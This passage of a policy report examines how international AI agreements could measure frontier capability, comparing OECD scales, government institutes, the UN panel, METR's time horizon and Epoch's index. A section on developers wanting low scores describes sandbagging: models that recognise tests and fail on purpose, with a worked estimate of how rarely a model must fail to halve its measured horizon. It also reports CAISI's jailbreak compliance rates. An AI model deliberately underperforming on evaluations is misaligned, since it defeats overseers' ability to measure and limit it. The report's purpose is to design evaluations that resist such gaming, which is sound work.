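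The wording is also open to dispute. In one chapter the OECD requires AI to have "most aspects" of a level, and in another it says AI at a given level can simulate all of them. Under the stricter reading, language models would probably drop to level 2 for language, because the experts thought they lacked sound analytical reasoning. The scales are also inconsistent about when AI will stop inventing facts. The OECD expects this at level 5 for knowledge, but puts the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3 for metacognition.

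Reviewers couldn't use the OECD's scales to check a particular company or country, because the ratings describe the state of the art in general. There is also no scale for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The OECD designed the indicators for education and employment policy, and *The OECD AI exposure measure* uses them to estimate which occupations are closest to what AI can do.

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, but early that year its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still listed updating as a priority for the months ahead. The November 2024 ratings cover an early version of OpenAI's o1 but none of the stronger reasoning models that followed. On FrontierMath, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations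 body. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* lists a project team of nine people, who also work on education and occupations.

Ratings could become more frequent, as the OECD has proposed a monthly survey of experts. It has also proposed its own tests for levels that lack good benchmarks, with development starting in 2027. It has long experience of defending statistics that governments dislike, and in November 2026 it updated the framework that protects their quality and credibility (OECD, 2026). For now, the scales would work best as a slow way to warn that AI has reached a given level. Parties could agree to meet if AI reached level 4 in problem solving, for example, but they would need another measure to see how fast it was getting there.

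### The network of government institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

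The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. Each government pays for its own institute. The British and American institutes have tested some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers.

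The new name suits the network's remit of improving methods of measurement. The network does not publish a joint score. Its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers choosing existing tests, running them and finding faults in them. It does not cover building new tests, evaluating agents or interpreting results, all of which the maintainer of an index would have to do. Members plan to work on agents next.

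According to the guide, evaluators should always score models' answers in the same way, but they need not always give every model the same prompt. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that works well for one model and badly for another gives a misleading comparison. A pledge about maximum capability would therefore need the best result each model can produce, and the maintainer would have to show that it had tried equally hard with all of them.

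### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest political support. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China voted in favour and the United States against. No more than two members may share a nationality, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and China and the US each have two. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the two Americans' participation doesn't commit their government.

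The UN panel's task is to write an annual scientific assessment of non-military AI. It reviews existing research but does not test models, and it can't set rules or enforce standards. Its July 2026 report was preliminary (United Nations, 2026), and its first full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report plots benchmark scores that Epoch AI collected, and its summary cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel therefore already uses both kinds of measure that an agreement might adopt.

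In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), five researchers at Umeå University point out that the panel warns that governments mostly see the test results developers choose to share, but takes its own evidence largely from developers and organisations close to them. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it has not published its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They want pooled funding, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and a barrier between the scientists and their secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policy aims.

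The International AI Safety Report has a role similar to the UN panel's, and its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs that panel. More than 100 experts prepared the 2026 edition, with support from over 30 countries and multilateral organisations (Tiedrich, 2026, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*). China nominated a member of the advisory panel for the first edition, in January 2025. That year the report's leaders decided that an annual edition was too slow and began publishing shorter updates, as they explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The report could explain an index to governments, but it has no testing programme to maintain one.

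### METR and Epoch AI under contract

The parties to an agreement could instead pay the organisations that already produce these metrics. METR has worked inside AI companies, and Epoch AI publishes its data and code and rates models from many countries, including China. A contract could also fund work that neither can easily afford alone, such as timing people on week-long tasks.

Epoch AI and METR are both based in the United States, and neither has Chinese members who could vouch for the results in China. They also have ties to the companies they rate. Google DeepMind funded the development of Epoch AI's method, and METR needs developers' consent to examine unreleased models. Public money would reduce the reliance on company funding, but the index would then depend on the states it rated. To limit that dependence, the states could pay into a common fund several years in advance, with no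 power to cut it after an unwelcome result.

They could also hire two contractors in different countries to calculate the index separately. As with the separate temperature records, governments that distrusted one index could consult the other. The two contractors would have to use different tasks, because two indices based on the same faulty data would agree even though both were wrong.

| Candidate | Chinese participation | Tests models itself | Access to unreleased models |
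|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | Not a member | No | No |
| Institutes' network | Not a member | Yes, through member institutes | Some institutes, by agreement |
| UN panel | Two of 40 members | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Adviser on the first edition | No | No |
| METR | None | Yes | With developers' consent |
| Epoch AI | None | Partly | Not routinely |

The candidates with Chinese participation don't test models, and those that test models have no Chinese participation.

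### When a state measures its rival

Without a shared maintainer, national institutes will compare models on their own, as the American one already has. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 public and private benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own servers without the company's help.

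The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

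A Chinese official could object to the choice of tests without disputing any result. CAISI tested for Chinese government propaganda but not for American narratives. Nobody in China could repeat the private tests or run the closed American models on their own machines. CAISI also doesn't claim to be neutral. It promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement when it wrote about the institutes' network (CAISI, 2026).

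These objections don't show that the scores were wrong. Epoch AI, which has no such mandate, also finds that Chinese models trail the frontier. But a government that had to accept limits because of a rival's measurements would want to repeat the measurements itself, and even accurate results are of little use in a negotiation if it can't.

### Keeping the tasks secret and the results credible

A maintainer has to hide its tasks from developers and still persuade governments that the tasks are fair. According to AISI, Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons and ways around safeguards.

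The maintainer could use cryptography to show that it did not swap tasks after seeing the results. Before testing begins, it would publish a hash of the task files, a short code that a program calculates from them and that changes if anyone alters a single character. When it retires the tasks, it would publish them so that anyone could recalculate the hash and check that the two match. A match would not show that the tasks were well chosen or that nobody leaked them.

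Each party could contribute some of the tasks to make the selection fairer. A November 2026 brief from the UN panel, described in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, gives another reason to do this. It found large gaps in how well AI performs in many underrepresented languages and recommended tests that native speakers help to write. Each added language would change what the index measures, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on each language's share of the tasks.

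Letting states contribute tasks would give them an opportunity to cheat, but it would also give the maintainer a way to detect cheating. Suppose five states supply 40 tasks each. A model from state A passes 28 of its own state's tasks (70%) and 80 of the other 160 (50%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 40 comparisons. State A's tasks may be easier, so the maintainer would check how foreign models did on them. If those models also passed about 70%, the gap would be no reason for suspicion.

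A stricter rule would exclude a state's own tasks when rating its models. Models from different states would then be rated on slightly different sets of tasks, but item response theory can adjust for the difference.

### Testing unreleased models

A developer won't want to hand an unreleased model to an international body, and the body won't want to send its secret tasks to the developer. They could bring the model and the tasks to a secure site, where a computer with no outside connection would run the tests and release only the scores. Inspectors from several countries could examine the hardware and the scoring program beforehand. A large model would need a lot of specialised equipment, so the site might have to be a sealed part of the developer's own data centre.

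Alternatively, each country's institute could test its own developers' models using a common method. To check the institutes, the maintainer could ask all of them to test the same ten open models. If four institutes agreed and the fifth got scores three points lower on an index like Epoch AI's, the difference would equal about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The maintainer could then find the cause or correct for it. An institute could still be honest about the open models and underrate a secret one, so foreign inspectors would have to attend some of the tests of secret models.

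Even evaluators with full access may underestimate what a model can do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately lower their scores, with or without human instructions to do so. If a pledge set a ceiling on scores, developers would have a reason to give such instructions. Evaluators would therefore need enough time and access to adjust prompts and tools, inspect the model's written reasoning and perhaps train it further on similar tasks. A quick test with only an ordinary user's access would give just a lower limit on the model's ability.

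### Changing the index without renegotiating the agreement

The EU's AI Act contains a procedure that negotiators could adapt. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties, if the model has "high-impact capabilities". The article calls for evaluating these capabilities with technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, but as adopted in 2024 it names no benchmark. Its only numerical threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training computation, above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though the provider can argue otherwise.

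The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Officials can therefore weigh several kinds of evidence, which no single index can do, but their decisions are harder to predict.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this standard rises as the frontier advances, counting the models that meet it would not show how far AI had progressed, and a stocktake would need a fixed scale instead.

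The Act's amendment procedure is more useful. The Commission can change the computation threshold or add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, a legal measure that supplements the law without a new legislative process. The Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

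No single government can block such a change, whereas the Wassenaar states can update their export controls only by consensus. An AI agreement could follow the EU's approach and let revisions take effect unless a set share of the parties objected. But EU states already accept majority votes and a common court. The US and China would probably each demand a veto, at least over revisions that tightened a limit.

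Whoever approves revisions, the maintainer should announce them before anyone knows which models they will favour. It could fix one version for each year and run the old and new versions together before each switch. The parties, not the maintainer, would decide how to convert any ceiling to the new version. If someone leaked tasks during the year, the maintainer would remove them and publish the results with and without them. When their manager made a late change, staff at the World Bank's *Doing Business* could not point to a written rule against it.

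Annual versions would add some error, but not enough to hide a strong trend. If each link between versions were typically off by two points, and the errors were independent, five links would typically be off by about 4.5 points in total (two times the square root of five). Over the same five years, frontier models would gain 70 points at the recent rate of 14 a year reported by Epoch AI. A fixed ceiling would be less reliable, because 4.5 points equals almost four months of progress at that rate.

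### Keeping measurement apart from politics

In the climate process, the IPCC calculates the values for greenhouse gases and governments choose which to use. A similar division of work could suit AI. The maintainer of an AI index could publish each model's score and uncertainty range, and leave the parties to decide what counts as a breach.

Suppose the ceiling is 165 and a model scores 167, with an interval of 164 to 170. The model counts as over the ceiling if the rule uses the central score, but not if the whole interval has to exceed 165. The first rule risks restricting models that are really under the ceiling, and the second risks allowing models that are over it. Which mistake is worse can't be settled with statistics, so governments should choose the rule before they see the scores.

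Governments should not be able to edit the index's scores. They approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the most serious problem for its independence. The UN says it has no power to review or approve its AI panel's findings, and an index would need at least that much protection. Still, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that bodies of this kind lose authority if they neglect either scientific credibility or political legitimacy.

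The separation can't be complete, because choosing the tasks and their weights involves deciding which abilities matter. The parties could make that choice openly and then leave the testing to institutes and contractors. The UN panel, or a committee like it, could audit the method. The US would have to accept a role for a panel it voted against, and China would have to accept tests from a network it doesn't belong to.

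Chinese and American institutes could start with a much smaller exercise, exchanging sets of tasks and each testing the same open models. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model or accept a limit, and both would find out whether they could get the same results.

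## How the measures compare when pledges are reviewed

Reviewers need a measure that stays usable as AI improves, tracks the right risk, has a constant unit, remains valid when its tasks change, is hard to manipulate and gives the same result when outsiders run it. The table compares the main public measures on these six criteria.

| Question | METR's time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index | Intelligence Index | OECD indicators |
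|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays measurable? | Only with ever longer tasks | Yes, while people keep writing harder tests | Yes, by replacing tests | Up to human level |
| Tracks the risk? | Partly: software and AI research | Partly: general ability, with a separate cyber index | Partly: built for people choosing a model | Little: no cyber or biology scale |
| Constant unit? | No | Yes under its formula, which critics dispute | No | No, only ordered levels |
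| Survives new tasks? | The doubling time does better than the hours | Mostly, though each refit moves scores a little | No | Unknown |
| Hard to manipulate? | No, a few long tasks decide the result | Fairly, but some scores come from developers | Fairly, with 60% of the weight on private tests | Fairly, but a few experts can tip a rating |
| Reproducible? | Calculation yes, most tasks no | Calculation yes, some tests no | Total yes, private tests no | No, it rests on expert judgement |

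Artificial Analysis re-bases the Intelligence Index too often for comparisons over several years, and the OECD's levels are too coarse for a yearly review, so the time horizon and the Epoch index are the better candidates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie its scale to an outside unit such as human time. But a minister can picture a time horizon of one month's work more easily than an Epoch score of 180 points.

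### A hypothetical review

In a hypothetical agreement from late November 2026, a group of states that includes the US and China makes two pledges and arranges to review them a year later. The first is that no developer in their territory will build a model with a 50% time horizon above 167 hours, or one working month. The second is that the frontier will advance at no more than half its present rate. Both pledges also cover models that companies use only internally. At the time of the agreement, the best models have a horizon of about 40 hours, and this horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months.

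### Checking the ceiling

If nothing slows frontier progress, going from 40 hours to 167 would take 2.1 doublings, or 7.4 months, so models would reach the ceiling in early July 2027.

The reviewers can't be sure of that date, because measured horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if all the human times were off the same way, as ErnestScribbler found. In time, this error equals

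log2(2.3) × 3.6 months = 1.2 × 3.6 months = 4.3 months

A model that METR measured at exactly 167 hours might have a true horizon of 73 hours or 384. To be safe, the reviewers would have to act when a model measured 73 hours, in late February. To be sure of a breach before accusing anyone, they would have to wait for a measurement of 384 hours, in mid-November, almost nine months later. If the growth limit worked and the doubling time rose to 7.2 months, the same error would equal 8.7 months in each direction.

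Instead of setting a limit in hours, the parties could choose a reference model and promise to build nothing stronger. Errors in the human times would then matter much less, because they affect the reference model and the model being compared with it similarly. But the reference model must already exist, so this only works for a ceiling at or below the present frontier. The difference between two strong models can also be hard to measure when few tasks remain that either one fails, as Cotra noted of Claude Opus 4.6.

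A ceiling on the Epoch index would be somewhat more precise. The top models' intervals extend about three points each way, or about 2.6 months of progress at 14 points a year. Refitting the index could still push a model's score over the ceiling months after its release, so the agreement would have to name one fixed version of the index. The parties would also have to decide what makes a score of 180 dangerous, for example by studying what existing models with similar scores can do.

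### What half the rate means

The growth in the time horizon over a year is 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months).

| | Present rate | Half the present rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Growth in one year | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Horizon after one year, starting from 40 hours | about 400 hours | about 127 hours |
| Gain on the Epoch index in one year | 14 points | 7 points |

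Half the present rate is still fast. It is close to the older trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. On the composite index it is seven points a year, close to the six that Epoch AI reports for non-reasoning models. The pledge would therefore return progress to roughly its pace in the early 2020s, but from a much higher starting point. Frontier models would still pass the 167-hour ceiling after about 15 months.

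The two halved rates also set slightly different limits. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to one doubling of the task horizon. At that ratio, seven points a year allow 1.4 doublings, or one every 8.6 months. If the task horizon doubled every 7.2 months, the index would rise 8.3 points in a year, so the states would keep the pledge on the task-horizon metric but break it on the index. They would therefore have to choose the measure before the year began.

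### Whether one year of data is enough

METR estimates that the choice of tasks often moves a horizon by one doubling in either direction. If the errors at the start and end of the year were independent, the measured growth would be uncertain by about 1.4 doublings (the square root of two). If states halved the rate, the horizon would grow by 1.7 doublings, and reviewers might measure between 0.3 and 3.1. If states ignored the pledge, it would grow by 3.3 doublings, and reviewers might measure between 1.9 and 4.7. A result between 1.9 and 3.1 doublings, or roughly fourfold to eightfold growth, would therefore be consistent with either case.

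This is probably too pessimistic if METR uses the same tasks for both measurements, since some of the errors would cancel. It may be too optimistic if METR has to replace the task suite during the year. METR (2026) described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition" when it released the January version.

The Epoch index would be better at proving a flagrant breach. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Epoch AI's frontier rose by 12.5 points, with an interval of 9.3 to 15.8. A limit of seven points a year would have allowed 5.9 over those ten months, so even the low end of the interval was above the limit. Smaller breaches would be harder to prove, because in most years neither model would be an anchor like GPT-5 and both scores would have an error of about three points. The difference between them would be uncertain by just over four points, making a real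 gain of nine points hard to distinguish from a permitted gain of seven.

A year of apparent compliance could also be a coincidence. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. Bogaart and colleagues call this GPT-4's "record run" at the top of the index. A review in February 2024 would have found almost no growth, even though nobody had pledged to slow down. By December the top score had risen another 16 points.

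The time horizon also grows at different speeds in different years. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Reviewers would have to distinguish the effect of a pledge from changes of this size. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January revision, includes a prediction that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 anyway, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets. Frontier growth had not visibly slowed by November 2026. If it did slow during the review year, states might keep the pledge without having done anything.

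Reviewers can't solve this by looking for the first signs of a slowdown. On its page of time-horizon results, METR explains why it doesn't fit a curve that eventually levels off. With data only from the rising part, small differences produce very different final levels.

More access would be of limited help. Mowshowitz notes that after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR still had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around its twofold estimate. If reviewers could measure a halving with the same relative precision, they would report progress at between a third and three quarters of its old rate. They could say that progress had slowed, but not that its rate had halved. METR also wrote in its assessment of Anthropic that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so disclosing it might not have settled the number.

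Waiting longer helps, because the difference between keeping and ignoring the pledge grows each year while the measurement error stays roughly constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. With about three years of data, reviewers could therefore distinguish a doubling time of 110 days from one of 219, but not one of 131 from one of 150.

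### A path instead of a yearly limit

The states could combine the level and the rate by agreeing on a path from a fixed starting point. If m is the number of months since the start,

permitted horizon = 40 hours × 2^(m / 7.2)

A frontier that kept doubling every 3.6 months would exceed the path by a factor of 2.3 after 8.7 months, 3.2 after a year and 10 after two years. Separate yearly limits would give a country that broke the pledge in the first year a higher starting point for the second. Under a path, the excess would remain until growth slowed enough to remove it.

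The path also handles uneven progress better than a yearly review does. A path rising seven points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 would have allowed a gain of 12.3 points by December 2024. The frontier gained 16.5, an excess of only about four points, which is hardly more than the error in comparing two models. A yearly review would have shown full compliance followed by a large breach.

A path allows developers to save up unused growth and then release a much stronger model. States worried about sudden jumps would need a second limit on how far one model can exceed the last. The path also drifts if the maintainer changes the tasks or refits the index, so the starting point and the limit have to move to the new version together.

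### Why countries can't divide the total

Capability scores can't be added up the way climate negotiators add up national emissions, because two models with scores of 150 do not make a model with a score of 300. For a dangerous ability, the best model anywhere matters most. A country responsible for 2% of the world's emissions could ignore its climate pledge without changing the total much, but a single company can raise the AI frontier. The agreement would therefore depend on every country that has a leading developer, because restraint elsewhere would not compensate for a breach.

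Total computing capacity matters for some purposes, because a government that can run a million copies of a model can do more with it than one that can run a thousand. Reviewers could add up the capacity available for running models at data centres in each country, but that would measure how much AI a country can use, not how capable the best model is.

It is also hard to assign some models to a single country. In July 2023 the British company Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, which it made by further training Llama 2-70B, a model Meta had published two days earlier. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's model scores 113.6 and the British version 116.8. A national table could credit Britain with all 116.8 points or only with the difference of about three, and the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that even that difference is doubtful. Epoch AI lists four organisations for another model, StarCoder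 2. Even a single company may have its headquarters, researchers, investors and data centres in different countries.

Models also cross borders. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so a country with no AI companies could get a model that strong without doing any research. Methods spread too, through papers and researchers who change jobs. If a laboratory in one country publishes a better training method and a company in another uses it, both have contributed to the new model, and no formula can determine how much each contributed.

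States can still be held to commitments they control, such as requiring their own developers to test models, report the results and stop at an agreed capability level. The stocktake would use the capability measure for the world as a whole, and the national reviews would check whether each government had kept its commitments. This resembles the climate process, except that nobody could calculate how much one country's actions had lowered the global figure.

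A ceiling and a growth limit would also affect countries differently. Suppose the states had agreed in July 2026 on a ceiling of 165 points. Anthropic's best public model was 2.5 points below that, about two months of progress at 14 points a year. Moonshot's was 7.7 points below, or six to seven months. The ceiling would have let Chinese developers catch up while American ones waited. If the agreement had instead limited each country's best model to a gain of seven points a year, the five-point gap would have remained. The leading country therefore has reason to prefer a growth limit, and the others a ceiling, even if all of them trust the measurements.

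### When developers want low scores

Most safeguards on AI tests, such as secret questions and checks for cheating, guard against developers making their models look better than they are. If a pledge caps capability, a developer near the cap would want its model to look worse, and secret questions don't prevent a model from failing on purpose.

A model could halve its measured horizon without deliberately failing very often. With a slope of 0.6 in METR's formula, this takes a drop of 0.6 in the log-odds of success. To appear to have a horizon of 100 hours, safely below the ceiling, a model with a true horizon of 200 hours would have to pass 35% of the 200-hour tasks instead of 50%. On easier tasks that it could pass 80% of the time, it would have to pass 69%, deliberately failing about one in seven of the runs it could have passed. Such failures would be hard to spot because models sometimes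 pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Developers could also lower a score without deceiving anyone directly. They could give evaluators a low-effort setting or withhold the tools that work best with the model. A developer could even avoid a score by allowing only three tests, because the Epoch index requires at least four usable results. The agreement would have to treat a model without a score as over the ceiling.

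The assurance checklist that METR used for GPT-5 would be weaker evidence if a pledge set a ceiling, because the company answering it would benefit from a low result. The open questions listed in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, include how to make thresholds harder to game.

Customers want a model that works, so a developer can't easily sell a strong model while showing evaluators a weak one. Reviewers could buy access anonymously, test the model themselves, and compare their results with the official ones. They can't do this for a model that only its developer uses.

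A growth limit creates a different incentive, to score high at the start and low later. Developers might rush out strong models before the starting date to get a higher baseline. The 2023 proposal to limit training computation avoided this by using a date that had already passed. Release timing also matters, because more frequent releases can "mechanically" look like faster progress, as Epoch AI warned in its study of whether progress had sped up. It checked its results by drawing straight lines between record-setting models. A company could likewise make its progress look slower by holding back a model until just after the review. Dating models by their first internal use would remove most of the benefit of waiting, if reviewers could find out when that was.

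### One number or several

A single number is easier to explain than ten indicators, which would let a government that missed one target point to another it had met. More indicators also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach, about 40% of reviews will include at least one false alarm.

A general capability score omits much of what determines risk. For instance, it hardly covers judgement. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Judgement could improve rapidly while progress on checkable tasks slows, and neither composite indices nor task-horizon metrics would detect that improvement well.

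The measures also leave out safeguards. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests and the American models with 8%. Two models with the same capability score could differ this much in how easily criminals can use them, but a ceiling on capability would apply equally to both, and developers would get no credit for better protection.

Other industries can set a limit on risk directly. According to the OECD, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Experts at the summit doubted that AI regulators could do the same yet, because AI systems keep changing, serve many purposes and have caused few recorded incidents. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing its thresholds. Several said it was difficult to translate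 a capability threshold into a level of risk. They also discussed the value of several kinds of evaluation, including studies with human participants, and warned against using the same standard in fields with very different evidence.

A small set of indicators could cover the main gaps.

| What reviewers want to know | Possible indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is the frontier moving? | Epoch index, with the time horizon as a second opinion | Both lean towards coding, and the index includes the time horizon |
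| Can a model do something specific and dangerous? | Cybersecurity index, or a trial of whether it helps novices | Trials are slow and expensive |
| Do its safeguards work? | Share of malicious requests it answers under standard attacks | Attackers find new methods |
| Does its developer supervise it internally? | Share of the model's internal work that the developer monitors | Reviewers need access to the company |

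Averaging capability and safeguard scores would be a mistake, because better safeguards could then cancel out a dangerous increase in capability. The parties could instead use the capability score to decide which safeguards a model needs. They might require every model above a set score to refuse at least 90% of malicious requests under a standard set of attacks. By CAISI's figures, the American models would have passed and DeepSeek's would have failed. The rule would also need a test with harmless requests, or a developer could comply by making its model refuse almost everything.

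This arrangement resembles OpenAI's idea of limits that developers may cross only after reaching a safety milestone. It suits national pledges better than one global ceiling because a government can require safeguards from its own developers whatever happens elsewhere. A single number for the frontier is still useful in a stocktake, because the parties need to know whether their safeguards must keep up with threefold or tenfold growth in a year.

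### Whether publishing the trend encourages a race

Some people in AI safety think that publishing capability trends makes AI more dangerous, because companies and investors treat those trends as targets. They compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", since chip companies invested enough to keep up with the curve. Investors have used METR's trend in a similar way. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's measurements and called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on.

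Nguyen and Fithian write that the same graph also helped to build support for slowing AI down before the idea reached American front pages in summer 2026. They name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates of a slowdown. They also presume that the graph convinced many people that investments in AI would pay off. It is hard to say which effect was larger. METR first published the graph in March 2025, so it can't have caused the six years of growth that it showed, but it could have affected investment since then.

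Anthropic and Google already track their own progress with private indices and would continue to do so if public measurement stopped. Governments and voters would therefore lose more information than the companies would. Outside investors would also lose information, which is the strongest part of the case for secrecy.

A pledge that sets a limit could change how people use the number. A rising line would then show how close models were to the limit, as well as how much progress investors could expect. But people can also treat a limit as a target, so if it is 167 hours and a company's best model is at 40, its investors may ask why the company hasn't used the rest.

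A yearly ranking of countries would invite more claims of national dominance, like the US commerce secretary's after the DeepSeek comparison. The maintainer could instead publish one figure for the world frontier, with its uncertainty, and give individual models' scores only to the reviewers. But outside researchers could not then recalculate the figure or notice that someone had altered a model's score. To allow these checks, the maintainer could release the full data a year later, when the frontier would have advanced about 14 points at present rates.
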